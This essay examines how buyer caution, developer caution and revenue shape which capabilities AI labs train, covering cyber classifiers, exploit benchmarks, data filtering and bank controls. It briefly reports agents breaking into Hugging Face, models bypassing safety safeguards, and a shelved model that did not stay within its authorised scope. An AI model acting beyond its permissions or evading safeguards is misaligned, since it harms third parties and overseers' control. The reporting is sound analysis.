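Fable's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers. The weaker Opus 4.8 answers any request they flag, and the user gets a notice. By Anthropic's early figures, this *fallback* happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and in the rest Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. A bank that summarises loan files would seldom notice the fallback, though a software firm that asks for a security check of its own code would notice it more often.

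False alarms are hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in every million are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 99 harmful requests and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so 99% of its flags are mistakes. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

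### Keeping cyber tasks out of Opus

Opus is a line of general models that costs half as much per token as Fable 5. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to hold those skills down while the others improved. Programming did improve, with a score of 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, the software engineering test, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

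Anthropic took a simpler approach with its next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, it intentionally avoided practice tasks that trained cyber skills.

Opus 4.8 still got slightly better at them. On the CyberGym test, Anthropic measured 78.8% for Opus 4.8 with its safeguards off, compared with 73.1% for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview, the restricted model that came before Mythos 5, scored 83.1%.

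### What Opus 5 learned anyway

Opus 5, released on July 24, improved much more. Anthropic tested it with its safeguards off against Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
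| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

An *exploit* is a program that uses a flaw to do something the software's owner has not allowed. Opus 5 closed 99% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in the first row, and between 31% and 75% in the other four. Without any practice on cyber tasks, Opus 5 became about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained well behind at exploiting them.

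The likely reason is that finding security flaws overlaps with work that ordinary customers pay for. To repair a program that crashes, a model has to read unfamiliar code, follow a value through it and notice where the programmer's assumptions fail. Finding a security flaw takes the same steps. Turning the flaw into a working attack takes other specialised skills, which a model rarely practises when it fixes bugs or writes web pages. Anthropic could leave attack exercises out of the training data, but leaving out debugging as well would make the model far less useful to programmers.

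Such transfer has also occurred in biology. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. The company had not explicitly trained Mythos 5 for this, yet models of its class did better than sophisticated systems built for work on proteins.

The comparison with Mythos 5 can't isolate the effect of the missing tasks, because the two models differ in other ways. Mythos 5's higher price, for example, suggests it is larger. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to train Opus 5 twice, once with the tasks and once without. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi attributes the model's weaker skill only partly to the training Anthropic avoided.

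Outside testers also found a smaller gap. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an early version of Opus 5 attack three simulated networks and judged it similar to Mythos 5 overall. Opus 5 completed one company network in 8 of 10 attempts and got one step further than any earlier model on another. The networks have common weaknesses and no defenders who react, so they test the writing of new exploits less than persistence and planning, which long programming jobs train.

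So leaving out a target weakened one part of the skill and had little effect on the rest. It does not seem to have weakened Opus 5 much in other areas, since the model more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench, a set of hard software tasks.

Customers also had fewer requests blocked. Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic allows Opus 5, unlike Fable 5, to search source code for vulnerabilities. The classifiers still block penetration testing, exploit writing and searches of compiled programs when the source code is not available. Anthropic may have been more willing to allow source-code searches because Opus 5 is weak at exploiting vulnerabilities, so it gives less help to anyone who wants to use one they find. A lack of skill at finding vulnerabilities cannot be the reason, since Opus 5 finds them almost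 as well as Mythos 5.

### Whose caution it was

The developer's sum has so far left out the harm a capability might do in other people's hands. Let *M* be what the developer expects to lose through misuse, such as lawsuits, government orders and damage to its name. Let *K* be the cost of controls, as before, and *A* the sales lost because of false alarms. The developer trains the capability if

sum of max(*v*, 0) − *M* − *K* − *A* > *C*.

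In another invented example, a hacking skill costs $0.2 billion to train and would bring in $0.5 billion. If *M* is $0.4 billion and there are no controls, the total before training costs is $0.1 billion, which doesn't cover the training, so the laboratory leaves the skill out. If classifiers cost $0.05 billion, cut *M* to $0.1 billion and drive away $0.05 billion in sales through false alarms, the total rises to $0.3 billion. The laboratory then trains the skill but blocks it for most customers, as Anthropic did with Fable. If false alarms drive away $0.2 billion instead, the total is $0.15 billion and the laboratory leaves the skill out.

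A bank that switches the skill off does not reduce *M*, because other customers can still misuse their copies. A developer that fears misuse can therefore leave the skill out of training even if every cautious buyer can switch it off perfectly. This explanation fits Anthropic's documents best. Anthropic announced the Opus 4.7 experiment together with its plan to test new safeguards on weaker models before releasing any model as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone. For Opus 5, it listed the lack of cyber training under safety and stressed that the model did not advance the frontier in risky skills.

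Government pressure was severe, but most of it came too late to explain the decision. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that on June 12 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

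Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 two months before the order, and Opus 4.8 was already answering Fable's flagged requests on June 9. Anthropic had been working with the government on security throughout the spring, so officials may have had some influence before the order. The change Anthropic reports making in response to the order is a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

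Customers' annoyance at false alarms also affected the classifiers. Anthropic stopped blocking searches for flaws in source code on Opus 5 "to help our coding customers develop more secure code". Those customers have demanding uses and wanted the model to do more. Their complaints could also give a developer a reason to leave a dangerous skill out of training, as in the last version of the example, because a model without that skill needs fewer blocks. Anthropic does not give that as its reason for avoiding cyber training.

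Its announcements of Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 also do not attribute the decision to buyers who wanted a less capable model. A developer's caution changed the shared model, and nothing suggests that a bank's caution did, so decoupling still holds in the strict sense.

But the suspension weakens the assumption that buyers can switch off an unwanted skill and avoid any drawbacks. A bank that used Fable only to read loan files lost access for almost three weeks because of a skill it never used. The order covered only the two models with the strongest cyber skills, so a bank on Opus 4.8 could have kept using it. Fable also came with a rule that Anthropic keep business customers' data for 30 days, and Opus 5 did not. Cautious buyers now have practical reasons to prefer a model without a dangerous skill, even if their own staff would never use that skill.

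### Astra and the newest models

OpenAI restricted who could use GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported that OpenAI released the model in September, about a month after it had triggered the company's safety protocols and OpenAI had paused it. Axios reported that month that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests, but the skill remains in the model whether OpenAI trains the refusal into the weights or uses a classifier to impose it.

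Restricting access to a capability keeps the revenue from security teams but depends on the safeguards working every day. If they fail, an attacker gets everything the model can do, whereas an attacker who gets past Opus 5's safeguards gets a weaker, though not harmless, tool. Restricting access also frustrates legitimate users. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers complain that the limits on OpenAI's middle tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models.

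OpenAI's practice is a mixture, however, because it also sells GPT-6 Cyber, a security variant built on Astra. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* gives the variant's score on ExploitGym as 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI says the variant beats Astra on most cyber tasks even where Astra does not refuse. If so, part of the gap between the two is a difference in skill, and ordinary customers have a model that did not receive some of the available cyber training. OpenAI kept that training target for security teams by moving it to a variant, much as it had done with GPT-5.5-Cyber.

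Anthropic now combines the two routes in one model. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are still the same underlying model, with Mythos open only to organisations that apply. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards just as strong. Better classifiers can therefore reduce false alarms without the developer leaving anything out of training.

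Anthropic did limit the model's gains during training in some kinds of AI research, including designing language models and writing fast low-level programs for AI chips. Help Net Security reports that the model's performance in these areas stayed about level with that of Opus 5.5, the September successor to Opus 5, and that Anthropic found no effect on related skills such as programming.

This case is harder to reconcile with decoupling than the Opus case, because it concerns Anthropic's most capable line. The argument's fourth premise depends on the developer's own staff wanting a capability, and few organisations have more use for an AI that improves AI than an AI laboratory. If Anthropic's engineers work with the same weights, the company has given up something it would find valuable. But the limit only kept the skill from growing, and Anthropic chose it because such skills could speed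 up AI development, a concern that has little to do with a bank's loan records.

The Opus line is still close behind Mythos on security. In an Anthropic test with 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. The two scored about the same in another Anthropic test, according to Astera's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*. It is unclear from these scores whether Anthropic also kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training.

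Caution can also delay training as a whole, which holds back every capability without removing any. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that at the end of November Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* adds that pretraining would begin in January 2027 instead of November. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the delay precautionary and said that no incident had prompted it. The company first wanted better protection for the model's weights and higher alignment standards.

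### Filtering what a model reads

Leaving out practice tasks affects only post-training. The model is still trained on text about security, biology and other subjects during pretraining. Researchers have tried to remove a subject from pretraining by filtering out text about it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text related to biological weapons. They flagged suspicious documents with a word list, then used a small classifier to choose which of those to drop. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The models did little better than chance on tests of the removed knowledge and showed no visible loss on unrelated subjects. The knowledge was also hard to restore through later training. But the models could still reason about a document they were given, so filtering offers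 less protection when a model can look things up.

Anthropic researchers got a more modest result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Filtering the pretraining data cut a model's margin over random guessing by a third on questions about weapons of mass destruction.

Dropping whole documents wastes harmless text, since a long, useful article may contain only one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead. In one version of the method, the model still reads a flagged token but isn't trained to produce it, because the training algorithm leaves that token out of the average −log *p* it minimizes. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering tokens reduced medical skill as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to other skills.

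The filter also worked better in larger models. The largest model tested, which was still tiny compared with commercial ones, needed about 7,000 times as much computing to reach a given level of medical skill as it would have without the filter.

### Skills in removable parts

Filtering a subject out of the training data produces one model, which lacks that subject. A developer that also wants a full version has to pay for a second pretraining run. Other researchers are trying to get both versions from a single run by confining the subject to weights that the developer can delete afterwards.

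Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe one such method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Before training, they reserve some of the weights for the unwanted subject. An ordinary training step changes each weight *w* by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error:

*w* ← *w* − *η* × *m* × *g*,

where *g* is the gradient (how fast the error grows as *w* increases), *η* sets the size of the step, and *m* is normally 1. When the text is about the unwanted subject, the method sets *m* to 0 for every weight outside the reserved part, so only the reserved weights learn from it. On text known to be harmless, the model practises with the reserved part switched off, so that it does not come to depend on it. At the end the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

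The researchers tested this by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At equal general ability, the model had less knowledge of biology than one trained on filtered data. The method was also less affected by wrongly labelled text. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it tends to absorb biology from unflagged passages.

The Allen Institute for AI designed FlexOlmo, a larger model from 2025, to let owners of private data withdraw their data. Each owner trains an *expert*, a block of weights that joins a common model. Anyone who runs the model can include or leave out an expert without further training. The designers tested versions with up to 37 billion weights. A developer could use the same structure to leave an expert out of a bank's copy.

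These methods work better for leaving out knowledge than for leaving out habits. Text about viruses looks different from text about mortgages, so a classifier can separate them. A cautious bank worries most about long unsupervised work, which draws on planning, persistence and tool use. These are hard to leave out because a model needs some of each to read a complicated loan file well. Opus 5 illustrates the difficulty, since it learned to find security flaws from training aimed at other things. A developer might do better to split the model just before training on long tasks and store the effect of that training as a separate set of adjustments. The experiments on biology and medicine did not test this approach.

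### What cheap limited versions would change

The fifth premise of the decoupling argument depends on the cost of a separate model. In the banks' example, that model cost $0.5 billion and brought in $0.1 billion in extra revenue. If the laboratory could produce it by deleting part of the shared model, and spent $0.06 billion on testing and support, it would gain $0.04 billion. Serving it might also be cheap, because the two versions would share most of their weights.

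Banks would pay the extra $0.1 billion only if deletion gave them something that a switch does not. Events like the suspension of Fable 5 give them a reason to pay, and so would a regulator that accepted deletion, but not a switch, as evidence of safety.

If a model had removable parts, cautious buyers could get their own version but would have less influence over the shared one. The developer could train the capability in full and delete it for buyers who object, so their objections would no longer be a reason to leave it out of training. The developer's own caution would no longer be a reason either. If Anthropic had had a reliable way to delete hacking skills from the public version of Opus 5, it could have trained the model on cyber tasks and sold the complete version to security teams.

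Filtering training data makes it cheap to produce one limited model for everyone but expensive to produce two models, one with the capability and one without. It therefore suits knowledge that almost no paying customer wants, such as how to make a biological weapon. For such knowledge, the sum of *v* is close to zero and *M* is large, so the developer has little reason to keep it for anyone. Many customers are eager for unsupervised programming, so no filter would make removing it from the shared model attractive to the developer.

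A bank that uses the model over the internet could not check for itself that part of the model had been deleted, because it never sees the weights. It would have to trust the developer or an outside auditor, much as it now trusts that a capability is switched off.

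## Who pays for training, and what cautious buyers have changed

Two of the assumptions behind decoupling are about money. One is that demanding uses and the developer's own staff pay for the training, and the other is that cautious buyers who restrict a model keep buying it. Both can be checked against company accounts and news reports from 2026.

### Customers' money and investors' money

The best figures are Anthropic's, because the company had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. In the table below, the operating loss is operating costs, including training, minus revenue. The annual and half-year figures come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and the third-quarter figures from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

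| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.57 billion | 97% |

Until 2026, investors covered most of Anthropic's costs. The company trained its models for customers it hoped to have, and the training then helped attract them. Daily Sabah credits Anthropic's early focus on coding with drawing in its business customers. A bank's objection to autonomous coding in 2025 therefore had to outweigh both what other customers were already paying and what investors expected the skill to earn later.

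By 2026 customers were covering nearly all of the costs. Demanding customers alone could have paid for the training if they brought in a little over half of the revenue. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of the year Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, or about $10.8 billion. Computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion, or 55% of that amount. Including researchers' pay would raise the share. For the decoupling argument to hold, though, demanding customers have to cover only the cost of the particular capability they want.

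### How much comes from coding

The available figures suggest that programmers spend far more than other office staff, though they don't separate the two groups precisely. PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies, put Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at $2.5 billion a year in recurring revenue and 54% of the enterprise coding market. That is about 5% of Anthropic's total revenue, which was running at $46 billion a year in the second quarter. But this understates coding's share, because companies such as Cognition and Factory sell their own programming agents and pay Anthropic for the underlying model. Anthropic's revenue was also growing so fast that a figure a few months old would be well out of date.

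*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that non-coding users of Claude Enterprise cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. At that rate, a bank that gave Claude to 10,000 such employees would pay less than $9 million a year. About 250 customers each spend at least $10 million, according to Financial Express, and the five largest brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $1.7 billion each on average. Spending is only a rough guide to how much autonomy a customer wants, because a large bill can come from millions of small requests as well as from long unsupervised work.

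Growth also shifts influence towards customers that keep increasing their use of the model. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that for every $100 a group of customers had spent a year earlier, it was spending about $900 by September 2026. If ten customers each spent $100 at first, and two of them were banks that did not increase their use, the other eight would have to grow to $1,100 each for the group to reach $9,000. The banks' share of the revenue would fall from 20% to about 2%, although neither bank had cut its spending.

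Demanding use now extends beyond programming. Hindustan Times attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude for software and office work. Claude Cowork, an agent for office staff released in January 2026, reads files, operates applications and carries out multi-step tasks. According to the prospectus, people adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. In September Anthropic began merging it with the ordinary chat application, so that a clerk can ask a question and then delegate a job in the same conversation. A bank that wants its staff only to ask questions will have to rely on its administrator's settings.

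OpenAI's revenue is harder to break down. The company has filed confidentially for a share offering, which Altman has said won't take place in 2026, so there is no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) suggests that Anthropic would suffer more than other laboratories if businesses cut their AI budgets, because it depends more on business customers. Anthropic therefore better supports the claim that demanding business customers pay for training. At a company that earned more from individual subscribers, people who want neither overnight coding nor a bank's restrictions would have more influence.

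### The laboratory as its own customer

Anthropic's staff may now be its most demanding users. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. More than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) measured the same growth in hours and found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee.

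Anthropic also valued its internal use of Claude at the rates it charges customers. By that measure, the use first exceeded the company's monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

The list price is a fair measure of the sales Anthropic gave up when its staff used its models, because Anthropic has had more demand than its chips could meet and could have sold much of that computing to paying customers. Normally, list prices would exaggerate what such use is worth to a company, because employees use a free tool for trivial jobs and the tokens cost Anthropic much less to produce than it charges for them.

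OpenAI has similar plans and aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would have to plan experiments, write and run code, and correct its own mistakes for long periods, which is nearly everything a cautious bank forbids an AI model to do.

Internal use weakens outside buyers because it adds a benefit that they cannot take away by leaving. Let *u* be what the capability is worth to the laboratory's own staff, and *L* the earnings lost when distrustful buyers withdraw. Those buyers can block the capability only if

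*L* > sum of max(*v*, 0) + *u* − *C*.

In the earlier example of a $1.0 billion capability, banks could block it by withdrawing more than $0.2 billion. If internal use were worth $0.9 billion instead of $0.3 billion, the banks would have to withdraw more than $0.8 billion. Once *u* alone exceeds *C*, the laboratory would train the capability even if no customer paid extra for it, as long as few left.

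Anthropic's commercial strategy supports the same conclusion. Anthropic calls using each Claude to build the next "closing the loop". Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, describes this loop as the core of the business plan and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without the loop. If Anthropic believes this, it will not give up autonomous research to satisfy a cautious customer such as a regional bank.

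All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and the company has reasons to make them look impressive. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that outsiders have not verified several of its operating measures. One of them is that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Anthropic does not define a contribution, which could be one line or a large set of changes, and the claim also advertises Claude Code. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the upward trend is more believable because several different measures rose steeply in the same months.

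A laboratory that uses its own models this heavily also suffers from their mistakes. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. That gives Anthropic a reason to train agents that are more autonomous, but also ones that staff can trust when nobody is checking. Ghaffary reports that safety monitoring took between 6% and 12% of the company's computing, depending on the kind of research. Anthropic's own use of its models therefore strengthens the case for training autonomy and restraint together, and a bank benefits from the restraint without having asked for it.

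### Banks restrict their agents and keep them

If restrictions keep cautious buyers as customers, we would expect banks to tighten their controls after a frightening incident rather than cancel their contracts. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and other organisations, tested this prediction.

Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards*, published on November 23, cites banking and industry sources on how banks responded. Several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to study how the models had got past their restrictions and whether their own systems had the same weaknesses. They then narrowed agents' credentials and separated agents more firmly from critical systems. One source described limits on how long an agent can keep working. Banks are also reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a malfunctioning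 agent, and testing backup procedures for loan processing and fraud detection in case they have to disconnect one.

Nearly all of these changes restrict how models are deployed. The banks changed what their agents could access, and all major US banks still use agents in areas such as payments and wealth management. No bank had suffered such an incident itself. The report supports the assumption that buyers who can restrict a model keep buying it.

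It also shows two ways the switch can cost the developer revenue. One anonymous source said the Hugging Face incident had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest models, but gave no figure for how many banks waited or for how long. Such delays cost the developer sales. Banks also now limit how much work an agent can do, partly to save money. Their smaller bills make them less valuable customers to the developer, while other customers' demand for autonomy is unchanged.

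The same banks can also be demanding buyers. One department may let a model only read loan files, while another runs agents that look for fraud all night. A developer assessing the bank's account will see payments from both. If the bank threatens to leave over the first department's worries, the threat is harder to believe because the second department would lose its agents.

One source concluded from the events of July that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. Banks that accept this will rely more on permissions and isolation and have less reason to pay a developer for a model that follows instructions better.

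### What it costs to leave

A customer's threat to leave has more influence when switching models is easy. Companies often route their requests through software that lets an engineer change models by editing one line, but *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by VentureBeat that suggests switching is still not very easy. The respondents worked on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, and 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application.

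Of those that had swapped models, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found it almost effortless. The new model did at least as well as the old one for 55%. The remaining 45% either saw performance drop and had to rework the application, or went back to the original model.

The difficulty comes from what engineers build around a model. They write instructions to suit it, connect tools in the format it handles best and design tests around its usual mistakes. PayPal found that it had to repeat any further training each time it changed models, and now does less of it. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that this surrounding software affects results more than the choice among leading models does. His remark implies that a rival's model would be good enough once engineers had adapted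 the software, which in one respect strengthens a buyer's threat to switch.

Suppose a swap costs a bank $150,000 in engineers' time, with a 45% chance that the new model does worse and needs another $200,000 of repairs. The expected cost is

150,000 + 0.45 × 200,000 = $240,000.

If an unwanted capability is a nuisance that costs the bank $100,000, the bank will complain but stay. If a change costs it $400,000, it will leave, as long as a rival offers a model without that change. Developers can therefore ignore customers' mild dislike of a change, but not serious obstacles it creates for them.

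The survey did not cover companies' reasons for swapping, and price is a likely motive for many. In the June article, Axios quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, calling the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential". So the 47% figure shows that buyers can leave, but it doesn't establish that they left out of caution. The respondents who had swapped may also have had the systems that were easiest to change.

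Declining an upgrade is much cheaper than swapping. A bank that refuses a developer's newest model and keeps the previous one has nothing to rebuild, and the developer still doesn't get the extra revenue it hoped for. Customers used this kind of refusal against Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

### What buyers won over data retention

On June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began to keep every customer's requests and answers for 30 days. It had previously offered eligible businesses zero data retention. The stated purpose was security. An attacker can spread a job across many sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless, and software can find the pattern only by comparing requests over time. Anthropic said it would not use the data for training.

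Regulated companies mostly understood the reason for the rule but still could not accept it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the obstacle is that a firm has to notify its customers, revise contracts and satisfy internal rules if it lets another company store its data. These firms could keep using earlier Claude models, which still came with zero retention. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5.

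They also had an alternative, because OpenAI promised in August that approved business customers could have zero retention on its most capable models. Anthropic had acknowledged that its retention policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, as Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Zvi lists the policy among Anthropic's troubles in the third quarter, alongside unpopular Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI. Revenue still grew by almost half in those three months, so the policy can't have cost Anthropic more than a fraction of its sales.

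At the start of September Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offered eligible customers zero retention until it was ready. An early version followed on November 23. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it worked on the design with more than 100 customers and consulted every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest banks helped decide who would hold the data and the encryption keys, and when a person could look at the data.

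Customers won control of the records, which a bank can now store in its own cloud account under its own keys. Anthropic's software scans them occasionally, for about 15 minutes at a time, and if it finds signs of an attack, the bank gets an alert with the details. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot see the records behind it. The records must still be kept for 30 days, although some headlines suggested otherwise, such as *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026).

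This is the clearest case in which cautious buyers made a leading developer change course. Anthropic changed its terms of service and its storage of records, but not Fable's weights. It says none of the new options alters the model's behaviour, price or usage limits. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds that its usage rules and real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic.

The buyers had several advantages that a campaign against autonomous action would lack. They were large, they had the same objection, and a rival already offered what they wanted. Anthropic could also satisfy them without giving up much, because moving the records to the customer's account did not defeat the purpose of keeping them. If banks asked Anthropic to stop training for long unsupervised work, it could not satisfy them without disappointing its programming customers and its own engineers.

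The banks wanted to use Anthropic's most capable models, and they spent months using their influence to shape the conditions that would let them. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, said the result lets the bank's teams "put frontier models to work safely". A bank that trusts the controls has one less reason to want a weaker model. Help Net Security cautions that the 100 customers were a self-selected group of large buyers. Smaller banks that dislike the capabilities themselves may not have taken part.

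### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI went further than a change in terms with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests. One reason was that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, the fault cautious buyers fear most.

Customers might have influenced this decision without commenting on it. Banks were worried about agents that exceed their permissions, and OpenAI could expect them to refuse a model that tended to do this. If OpenAI acted on that expectation, there would be no complaint or cancelled order to show it, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

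OpenAI's actions nevertheless fit a concern for its own standards better than a concern about lost sales to banks. It found the fault in its own tests, before the public could buy the model. If lost sales had been the main concern, OpenAI could have released the model to software firms willing to take the risk and let the banks wait. Instead, it withheld the model from all of them, including the customers with the most demanding uses.

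An agent that acts outside its authorised scope can also harm people who never bought it, as happened to Hugging Face in July. OpenAI has to include that harm in its own expected losses, whatever its cautious customers do.

Anthropic has made a comparable decision before a model existed, also based on its own judgement of its risks. According to the Indian Express, the company disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

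Neither case amounts to giving up on autonomy, because a developer can train a model to stay within its scope. OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Terra in October, and late that month Zvi was already waiting for a 6.2 version of Astra.
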